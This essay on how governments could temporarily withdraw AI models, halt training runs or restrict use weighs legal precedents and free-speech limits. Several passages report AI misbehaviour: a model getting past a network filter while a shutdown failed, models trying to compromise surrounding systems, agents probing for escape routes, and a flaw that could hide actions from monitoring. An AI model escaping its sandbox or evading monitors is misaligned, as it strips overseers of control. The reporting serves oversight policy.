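Regulators could find such gaps in advance. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes regular drills in which regulators time how long it takes to withdraw a model or halt a training run. Anthropic took less than five hours in June without a public rehearsal. A drill could use a test copy of the service to avoid affecting customers, but it would then miss some of the problems of a real withdrawal.

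Five hours may still be too long. O'Brien and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They suggest some restrictions should start automatically when a model crosses a preset limit. An official could order the developer to install such a limit. But if it is too sensitive, the model will keep shutting down needlessly, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

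### Published and stolen weights

These restrictions all depend on the developer controlling every copy of the model. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can refuse requests. But anyone can download published weights and run the model elsewhere. If the government then orders the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can take down its own copy, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

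Safeguards are also easy to lose. A filter on the developer's servers does not come with the weights, and a user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, place models that resist such retraining in their lowest category of readiness, for technologies with no working prototype.

Stolen weights create the same problem, and the developer may not know about the theft. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a thief can run it on a few.

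Orders to websites and cloud companies could still do some good. Websites that host the model's files could remove them, which would slow new downloads. Cloud companies could shut down copies running on their machines, much as web hosts shut down sites that sell illegal drugs. Running a model for a huge fraud campaign takes many chips, which the criminals would probably have to rent. But cloud companies could not stop someone who runs a single copy at home.

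The best time to restrict an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it, because the developer cannot take the weights back afterwards. A developer that waits four weeks for a test can still publish later. A short delay is therefore easier to justify for open weights than for a chatbot, even on weaker evidence. Outside researchers benefit from studying open models, but a few weeks' delay would do them fairly little harm.

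### Danger inside the company

A developer that withdraws a model from the public can keep using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing. One of the models involved had never been on sale, so a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the break-in.

A danger can also develop inside a company without any accident. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can do AI research, because a developer could use one to build a more dangerous successor before any customer had seen either model.

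An order on internal use could start with narrow limits, such as keeping the model off the internet, banning unsupervised runs that last for hours, or barring staff from using it to train other models. The strictest order would block access to the weights. But engineers have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, so even that order should let a named team test it on isolated computers.

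The June order restricted internal use by Anthropic's foreign employees but not by its other employees. An order meant to stop a dangerous use inside a company should specify that use rather than the nationality of the users.

Compliance is much harder to check here than after a public withdrawal. Barnett and colleagues suggest auditors who work inside the company, like the compliance monitors in finance, and protected channels for whistleblowers. An auditor could compare the record of which models ran on which chips with the list of permitted tests. But since a model can run on a few chips and a large developer has many thousands, small-scale secret use would be easy to miss, and an employee might be the only person to notice it.

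It makes more sense to guard the model's weights and record every time someone opens them than to delete them. Nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions. Deletion would also defeat the purpose of a temporary order, because the developer would have nothing to repair or restore.

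### Training runs and computing power

A large training run is easier to find than the use of a finished model because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer can save the run's progress, stop it, and resume it later. A short halt therefore mostly causes delay and expense, including the cost of any idle chips.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, rated how ready the technology for a halt is. They saw no technical obstacles to data centre inspections, continuous monitoring or limits on training computation. They gave the lowest rating to chips that could enforce a limit themselves. The ratings are preliminary and cover only whether the technology works, not what it would cost or whether a company would let inspectors in.

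An inspector also has to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If the inspector cannot tell, or does not trust the monitoring equipment, the surest way to rule out training is to switch the chips off. The company's customers would then lose access to its existing models too.

A halt on training does not restrict models that already exist. The developer could also make a finished model more capable through post-training, a later stage that usually needs far less computing power than the original training run. Barnett and colleagues treat limits on post-training as a separate power. An order that halts "training" should therefore specify whether it covers post-training, or the company and the regulator could reasonably interpret it differently.

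Cutting off computing power is useful mainly when a developer refuses an order or has lost control of its model. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents, because they bill for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct line between these companies and law enforcement, so that police can ask for a shutdown. If the developer owns its data centre, officials would need either its staff to switch the chips off or the power company to disconnect the building. Any of these shutdowns would also stop harmless models running on the same chips.

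This works only if officials know where the model is running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Barnett and colleagues think an AI system inside data centres is fairly simple to shut down, but one that has spread to personal computers may be impossible to stop. The last resorts they list as research topics include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, which could easily do more harm than the AI system.

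### How governments could lose these powers

Most of the world's AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easier to monitor. Barnett describes several ways this advantage could disappear. Smugglers could move chips to places where no government tracks them. Developers could learn to train one model across many small sites, each too small to attract inspection. And better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

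The computing power needed to build a given model falls each year by a factor estimated at anywhere from three to sixty. Suppose a government limits training runs to just below what a dangerous model needs today. Three months later, a developer could build the same model within the limit, using about three-quarters of the original computing power at the slower rate or little more than a third at the faster one.

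A fixed limit on computing power therefore suits a halt of a few weeks much better than one of several years. Barnett thinks restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably require limits on research itself. Such limits would be far more intrusive than stopping one training run, since regulators might have to track researchers and interview them about their work.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes the ability to respond quickly to urgent danger from a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. It calls the whole arrangement an "Off Switch" and concedes that a government could abuse it for authoritarian ends. A temporary order mainly needs the quick response, which requires less surveillance of research and less cooperation between rival countries than a moratorium.

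Barnett wants governments to prepare now by tracking existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location and stop working if they cannot confirm it, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He says the costs today would be relatively small, and that nobody will know in advance when it will be too late to act.

That uncertainty is a good reason for low-burden precautions such as sales records, but it can't justify every precaution, because the same argument would apply at any time. If chips stopped working unless they reported their location, whoever ran the tracking system would have power over every customer. Some buyers would look for chips without that feature, and a fault in the system could disable chips that a hospital owned.

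### Users who depend on a withdrawn model

Suddenly withdrawing an AI model used to be less disruptive. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and in 2022, Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They warn that in some industries, withdrawing a widely used model could cause deaths or serious economic damage.

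Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when the June order arrived, so few businesses could have built much on it. A model in service for a year would be much harder to withdraw. This is one argument for acting on a credible warning soon after release, when a mistaken order does the least damage.

The Mythos models were different because security teams had been using one since April. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. When Mythos 5 went offline, defenders kept those findings but lost a tool for finding more, while attackers could still use other models.

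In ITPro's article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a withdrawal could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they can't afford to invest in as many models. Both work for companies that sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. Their explanation is still plausible, because a small clinic is unlikely to pay for a second AI system it may never need.

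Withdrawing a model in stages can reduce the harm. The developer could close it to new users at once, disable the dangerous feature the same day and give hospitals a week to switch. This suits a fault that causes harm slowly. If a jailbreak is already circulating online, a week's notice gives criminals a week to use it, so the official may have to disable the feature for everyone and stage only the rest of the withdrawal.

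Exemptions can keep essential services running. The partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26 covered more than 100 American institutions, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues recommend approving safety-critical customers in advance, so that nobody has to compile a list during the emergency. Large companies would get onto such a list more easily than a rural hospital would. A rule that exempted every licensed hospital would be fairer than a list of names, though the developer would have to verify more accounts and protect them from theft.

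A fallback model may be the most practical answer for everyone else. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, the error messages directed software developers to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. An older model may be good enough to summarise medical notes but not to find a subtle flaw in a hospital's network. It can also fail at the same time as the newer one. Business Today's *Claude faces outage* reports that, during a later outage, Anthropic was investigating errors in Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 at the same time.

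A second supplier would protect against that kind of failure, but a company would have to test its software with the other model beforehand, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. It would also need to know roughly how long the withdrawal might last. David Sacks said in June that the administration wanted Fable 5 back "as soon as possible", which was too vague to help a business much in deciding whether to rebuild its software around a competitor's model.

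For the most important services, O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on conventional software or people, and writing this into the developer's contracts. The contracts should also suspend the developer's usual promises about availability in an emergency. Otherwise it might restore a dangerous model early to avoid paying compensation. They add that in some areas it would be safer to limit the use of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback. Hospital staff who have not done a task without AI for two years may no longer do it well, so the hospital should have them practise while the model is still working.

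## How long a restriction lasts and how it ends

A hospital that loses access to a model because of a restriction needs to know when it will get the model back. A restriction order can end on a fixed date, when the developer meets a stated condition, or when someone reviews the evidence and finds that it no longer justifies the order.

### Ten days without a hearing

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, can stop trading in a company's shares for up to ten days if it thinks investors need protection. It doesn't have to warn the company or hold a hearing. On April 29, 1975, it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin because the Canadian police were investigating whether someone had manipulated the share price. It then issued one ten-day order after another, 37 in all, and trading did not resume for a year. An earlier series of orders against the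 same company had lasted almost 14 months.

Samuel Sloan, a shareholder, challenged the suspension orders. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its powers. The SEC had argued that the ten-day limit applied to each order separately, so it could keep renewing a suspension as long as it decided every ten days that the public interest required it. The majority replied that this would allow an indefinite suspension without any hearing, and read ten days as the maximum for "any single set of circumstances".

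The SEC also complained that injunctions took time and evidence to obtain, but the Court thought Congress had given it ten days for that purpose. If the company had broken securities law, for example, the SEC could suspend the registration of its shares for up to 12 months, but only after notice and a hearing. The ruling therefore allowed the SEC to continue a case after ten days, provided it switched to a procedure in which the company could answer.

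Easy renewal had led to much worse abuses than Sloan's case. Justice William Brennan noted in a separate opinion that the SEC had kept one security suspended for 13 years and apparently never published its reasons. Justice Blackmun, concurring in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan*, was less sure than the majority that the law forbade renewal, because Congress had known about the practice and had not objected. A law on AI could avoid this argument by stating whether officials may renew an order on the same facts.

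If the Commerce Department had worked under a ten-day limit in June 2026, its order against Anthropic would have ended on June 22, eight days before the department lifted it. Officials would have needed to present their evidence at a hearing to keep the models offline longer. Anthropic could not have obtained that hearing under *Sloan*, because the decision interprets one securities statute, and Lutnick's letter had no end date for a court to enforce.

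A fixed expiry also suits shares better than AI models because a public warning can help protect investors after the restriction ends. The Court pointed out that after ten days the SEC could publish its suspicions and let investors judge for themselves. Warning a model's users would do little to protect the people those users might attack, and publishing the details of a jailbreak could help more people use the jailbreak.

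Short orders are also hard to challenge because they usually end before a court can rule. The last order against Canadian Javelin had expired two years before the Supreme Court's decision. The Court decided the case anyway because the SEC could easily suspend the same shares again. A developer challenging a restriction of two or three weeks would probably need a court to make the same exception.

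### Conditions for release

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a release condition when it stops a clinical trial. The FDA can issue the order, called a clinical hold, by telephone, and then has 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. After the company responds to each problem, the FDA has 30 days to reply. The trial stays suspended, with no time limit, until the FDA agrees that it may resume.

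In October 2024, the FDA placed a hold on Novavax's plans to test a flu vaccine and a combined flu and Covid vaccine, because a participant in an earlier trial had reported nerve damage. Novavax supplied more medical information, and in November the FDA concluded that the vaccine had not caused the illness and lifted the hold without requiring Novavax to fix anything. An AI developer could similarly end an order by showing that an attack blamed on its model had used a different model.

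When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, it did not know what conditions the plane would have to meet to fly again. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing was already rewriting the software. But in June, the agency's test pilots found in a simulator that a different computer fault could also push the nose down, and that pilots might not recover quickly enough. Engineers later found that some wires to the tail ran too close together.

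The agency lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after about 20 months. Before a plane could carry passengers again, it needed new software, wiring changes and a test flight, and its pilots needed new training.

If the grounding had expired after 90 days, airlines could legally have flown the plane from June 11, about two weeks before news of the second computer fault came out. The best argument against a short fixed limit is that investigators may need months to find out what is wrong, and the first repair may not be enough.

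But the agency had strong evidence to justify such a long order, since two of the planes had already crashed. An official who merely suspects a flaw in a model has a much weaker case for making the developer wait until every question is answered. Boeing also knew what had happened in the crashes. A developer that never learned why its model misbehaved could not meet a condition that required an explanation.

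An order restricting a model should state which test result would end it, so that the developer knows what it has to achieve. For example, an order might last until an outside evaluator has tried a jailbreak 1,000 times without success. The evaluator could then be about 95% confident that the jailbreak works less than 0.3% of the time. This result is useful but limited, because attackers who tried the jailbreak 100,000 times might still succeed almost 300 times, and a different jailbreak might work more often.

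A cautious official could still add new conditions each time the developer met the old ones. Officials sometimes have good reason to do this, as the FAA did when its pilots found the second fault. A law could borrow from *Sloan* and allow a new condition only if officials identify a new fault and give their reasons.

### Renewal and the burden of proof

A renewal hearing can end an order even if nobody has met a release condition. Suppose a man threatens to shoot his brother, and a judge orders the man's guns removed for a year. Shortly before the year ends, the brother asks for the order to be extended by another year. The man has finished a course of treatment and made no more threats, but two months ago he sent his brother a hostile message. The brother has to prove that the danger continues, or the order ends.

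Courts don't assign a number to clear and convincing evidence, but suppose it means a 75% chance. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the man is still dangerous, the brother has not proved enough and the order ends. If the man instead had to prove by the same standard that he was safe, the order would continue, because the chance of danger would have to be 25% or lower for it to end. Whenever the judge's estimate of the danger is between 25% and 75%, the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

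The burden of proof matters much less if the standard is "more likely than not." It then decides the case only if the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced or neither side presents any.

Courts would probably face many uncertain cases involving AI models. Suppose a developer retrains a model to remove a fault, and the judge, after hearing the test results, thinks the repair has a 60% chance of working. Under a clear and convincing standard, the model stays offline if the developer has to prove that the repair works, but returns if the government has to prove that it doesn't.

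A reasonable law could assign the burden of proof according to whether the order was based on proven harm or on suspicion. If the government has proved that a model caused serious harm, the developer should have to show that its repair works, as Boeing did. If the government acted on a suspicion, it should have to prove the danger at each renewal. If officials haven't confirmed the suspicion after several weeks of testing, the model shouldn't stay offline just because the developer can't disprove it.

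The length of each term also affects which models stay restricted. Suppose a judge wrongly renews an order against a safe model at one hearing in five, and wrongly releases a dangerous model just as often. If every hearing brings independent evidence, fewer than 1% of the safe models will still be offline after three hearings, but about 49% of the dangerous ones will be back in use. Longer terms would mean fewer hearings over the same period, which would keep more dangerous models offline but also more safe ones.

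The hearings would be much less useful if they repeated the same evidence, because the judge would probably make the same mistake each time, and up to a fifth of the safe models could stay offline indefinitely. The SEC's 37 orders had this problem because they relied mainly on one suspected fraud. A judge should be able to renew an order on old facts if the fault is still there, but only after the government shows that it has retested the model.

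### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026, AI companies also paused some of their own work without being ordered to. These pauses give some idea of how long repairs take and how companies decide they have done enough.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped its researchers from running its most advanced models on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says it let these tasks resume one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models would behave as intended.

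OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. By then, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It also published results from a simulation based on the test that led to the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while OpenAI's new model, Astra, never did. This was encouraging evidence about Astra, but the restarted run was meant to produce later versions, which might behave differently.

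OpenAI set its own conditions and decided when it had met them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House about one part of the slowdown, the delay of Astra. These accounts don't suggest that anyone outside the company had to approve the restart.

The escape that led to OpenAI's second pause happened 23 days after the restart, on September 20. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the model got past a weak network filter while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said its staff should pause a run after the most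 serious kind of alert if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

The escape suggests that OpenAI's August safeguards were not good enough, though an outside evaluator might have missed the weak filter too. A drill before the restart might well have shown that the automatic shutdown didn't work.

This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised additional safeguards before any restart and said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found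 vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models some connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed them and tightened its network restrictions.

OpenAI resumed frontier model training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The restart came three days after Florida filed its motion to require outside approval. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

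OpenAI again judged its own safeguards. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said in late October that they had not verified this.

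OpenAI's restriction on internet access during training outlasted the pause. The company now gives its frontier models stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access during training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company has not said what those safeguards would have to be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, still lists isolated computing environments (sandboxes) as its main protection during research. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have announced a return to live internet access.

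A ten-day order would have been too short for either of OpenAI's pauses or for the 18 days it took to bring back Fable 5. A first term of three or four weeks would have covered most of this work. But these figures may be too low, because OpenAI had a financial reason to restart quickly and had to pause a second time.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Unlike those measures, its next delay was not prompted by an incident. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For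 Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts the delay at "at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

The company is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

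In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. That should give outsiders a better view of the company's work, but Anthropic still appears to decide whether to start pretraining.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. The article concedes that the delay probably happened, because the company had already disclosed it in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. But those documents couldn't show whether the model's security was good enough by January. "Satisfied" is also a poor release condition, since the company decides what it means.

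### What an order would add to a pause

A legal order could specify the start date, the work it covers and the conditions for a restart, and let an outside evaluator check that the company complies. The evaluator would need access to the company's systems, because the public can't see whether a training run has started. A company that restarted early could face a fine or contempt of court, whereas one that broke a voluntary pause might face only bad publicity if someone found out.

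A law could also make competitors pause under the same conditions. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits six weeks when its competitors don't may lose much of its lead. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, several times longer than Anthropic's own wait. Companies also can't withdraw from a law as easily as from a promise. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back that promise in February 2026.

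Voluntary pauses still have the advantage of speed. OpenAI's September pause seems to have begun on the day its model escaped, and no agency or court could have been sure of acting that quickly. If the law turned every announced pause into an order that only the government could lift, companies might pause less often or keep their pauses secret.

A milder rule could let a company start its own pause but require it to tell a regulator what it had stopped and what would have to change before it restarted. The company would then give seven days' notice before resuming. A regulator that objected could ask a judge for a short-term order, but would have to prove that the danger remained. In OpenAI's case, this would have moved the September restart from October 1 to October 8 at the latest, unless a judge blocked it. METR and Redwood could have spent that week checking the repairs.

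## Free speech, property and due process

A developer or user who challenges a restriction in an American court could argue that the order suppresses speech, that it came without a fair hearing, or that it took property the government should pay for. A time limit greatly weakens the hearing and property arguments but does much less against the speech argument, because courts treat even a short loss of free speech as a serious injury.

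No court seems to have ruled on these arguments in a case about withdrawing an AI model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) try to predict in detail how such cases would go. Both want the government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. They expect a carefully written law to survive in court, but they advise legislators to assume that the First Amendment will give AI a high level of free speech protection.

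### Algorithms, weights and answers

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them in a form that other people read, teach and discuss. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge agreed with him in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999. But the appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and neither ruling binds other courts.

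They doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights, because people don't use them to express ideas to each other. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine uses, and claim that the appeals judges in *Bernstein* refused to protect it. The comparison is reasonable, but the claim goes too far, because the judges expressly left that question open. A developer could answer that a language model exists to produce language, so nobody can separate its working parts from its expressive ones.

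The case for protecting the model's answers is stronger. Mark and Scher don't think a court would treat the model itself as a speaker, but a person who uses a chatbot to write an essay is speaking with its help. Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. The argument is weaker for agents, which may do things their users never intended. An order that takes an agent offline because it broke into a company's servers restricts very little speech, far less than an order that withdraws a popular chatbot.

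The wording of an order also affects which test a court applies. If the order forbids a model to explain how to make a pathogen, a court may treat it as a restriction on the content of speech and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn restriction. If the order concerns what the software does, regardless of any message, the government only has to meet intermediate scrutiny, an easier test. Mark and Scher point out that courts have upheld limits on exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions and on sharing code for making untraceable guns.

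Mark and Scher think the government could pass even the harder test in some cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training two terrorist groups in law and peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect this reasoning to extend to a model that helps people make biological weapons. They are less confident about a model that might escape human control, because some judges may find that risk too abstract.

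### A restraint before publication

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before anyone publishes it, and American courts presume such orders are unlawful. Mark and Scher think this presumption would be the main obstacle to classifying AI research as secret. They would require the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

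In the Pentagon Papers case, courts stopped The New York Times for about two weeks from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War while they considered the government's request. The Supreme Court then let the newspaper publish. Justice William Brennan wrote separately that even the temporary orders had violated the First Amendment, and that giving judges time to think did not justify them. His view was not the Court's holding, but it shows that a short time limit may do little to justify an order that stops someone from publishing.

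The government did better in 1979, when a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb is designed. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. The break-in at Hugging Face has since given the government better evidence of danger, but the danger it showed is far less than that of a hydrogen bomb.

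They are more optimistic about orders that delay a model's release, which they compare to licensing. The Supreme Court has accepted licensing of speech under strict conditions, and it set out the most important ones in a case about film censorship.

### The *Freedman* safeguards

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because Maryland's procedure was unfair. The board had no deadline for its decisions, and if it banned a film, the theatre owner had to sue and persuade a judge to allow it. In the one reported case that gave the timing, the owner waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one.

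The Court did not abolish film licensing, but it required three safeguards:

- the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film
- the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any restraint before the court rules must also be as short as possible
- the court must reach a final decision promptly.

Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago's promise of a court hearing within five days of the film distributor's answer was not enough, because nothing required the judge to decide promptly afterward. The city's own review could also take more than seven weeks before the city went to court.

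If these safeguards apply to AI models, the restrictions proposed or imposed so far meet them poorly. The last row of the table shows one possible design.

| Order | Who must go to court | Limit on the restraint before a ruling | Prompt court decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical firearm order | The petitioner | About two weeks | Yes, after the hearing |
| June 2026 order | Anthropic | None | No |
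| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer | None | No deadline |
| An order designed to satisfy *Freedman* | The government | Ten days to file, then until a fixed date | Ruling by that date |

Choosing the fixed date is difficult. The Supreme Court praised a New York procedure against obscene books, in which the judge held a hearing within a day and ruled within two days after it. Engineers may need three or four weeks to test a model, whereas a judge can watch a film in an evening. The Court said that it was not setting rigid time limits and that different industries might need different ones. The government could reasonably ask for a few weeks on that basis, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

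*Freedman* also allows an early restraint only to preserve the status quo. Delaying an unreleased model preserves it, but withdrawing one that millions of people already use changes it, so a recall would probably be harder to defend than a delay of the same length.

The government may be able to avoid *Freedman*'s requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that ignores the content of speech does not need all of these safeguards, although it must still have clear standards and allow court review. Mark and Scher think safety tests aimed at a model's behaviour might count as ignoring content. But those tests usually consist of reading what a model writes, so a judge could easily disagree. A legislature would be wise to include the safeguards anyway, since they would add little burden.

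### xAI's speech claims

xAI, the company behind Grok, brought two cases that produced rulings in 2026, and they give a first indication of how judges respond when AI companies invoke free speech. Neither case was about withdrawing a model.

The first case concerned a California law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that the state was forcing it to speak. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his ruling. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help customers compare products. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood. xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which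 litigates for free speech, took California's side on this point, according to its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. The appeal seems to be undecided.

The case matters because regulators need information from developers to justify temporary restrictions. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the same appeals court blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. The judges objected that the law made companies give opinions about harmful content. A law that makes a developer describe its model's catastrophic risks could meet the same objection. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. For temporary restrictions, those facts might be test results and incident logs.

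xAI's second case was closer to a restriction on a model. Minnesota banned AI tools that let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image, from August 1. This resembles an order to remove one capability, since Grok could keep doing everything else. xAI asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) refused because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

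In September the same judge, Donovan Frank, also refused a preliminary injunction. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he found no threat of irreparable harm and thought the public interest strongly favoured the state. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) argued that a delay in suing does not make the loss of First Amendment rights less irreparable. The leading opinion in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) supports this argument, since it said that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is an irreparable injury.

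On October 2, a federal appeals court suspended the ban while xAI appeals. According to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges think generating an image is speech. The suspension shows that a court may halt even a restriction on a single, plainly harmful capability before deciding whether the restriction is lawful. Minnesota's law was permanent and covered every company, so a temporary order against one model, based on proof that its safeguards had failed, could fare better in court.

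### Barring a person from a chatbot

The user's rights are separate from the developer's. OpenAI can close someone's account without violating the First Amendment, which restrains only the government, but a judge's order to close it is government action. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run by law professor Eugene Volokh, made this point about Jane Doe's request to lock her alleged stalker out of ChatGPT. Volokh doubted that a judge could restrict the man's speech through a temporary order without hearing from him.

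*Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) supports that doubt. North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that accept children as members. Police found Lester Packingham through a Facebook post celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket. All eight justices who took part agreed that the law was unconstitutional, because it barred people from a major place for lawful conversation whether or not they misused it. But the Court said a state could pass a narrower law against conduct such as contacting a child online.

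The order in Doe's case was much narrower. It covered one company's products for about three weeks, and the user could still write and publish in other ways. An order that kept him off every chatbot for years would be more like North Carolina's law. Forbidding him to use any chatbot to threaten or contact Doe would be safer. Even a ban on using a chatbot to write about her might go too far, since he may need help drafting a letter to his own lawyer.

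Unlike Packingham, Doe's alleged stalker had not been convicted of a crime, yet a judge restricted his access without hearing his side. In that respect he had a better claim. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), a Maryland judge had banned a white supremacist group's rallies for ten days without telling the group about the court proceedings. The Supreme Court set the order aside, despite its short duration, because officials had not tried to notify the group. In Doe's case, the court could have sent the man notice of the May hearing and appointed someone to represent him, since another court had found him unfit to stand trial.

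A fair hearing would also bring the order closer to *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's physical safety. Zackey Rahimi had assaulted his girlfriend in a car park and fired a gun as she fled. A Texas court found that he had been violent and was likely to be violent again, and issued a protective order. Federal law barred him from having guns while that protective order lasted, but police later found some in his home.

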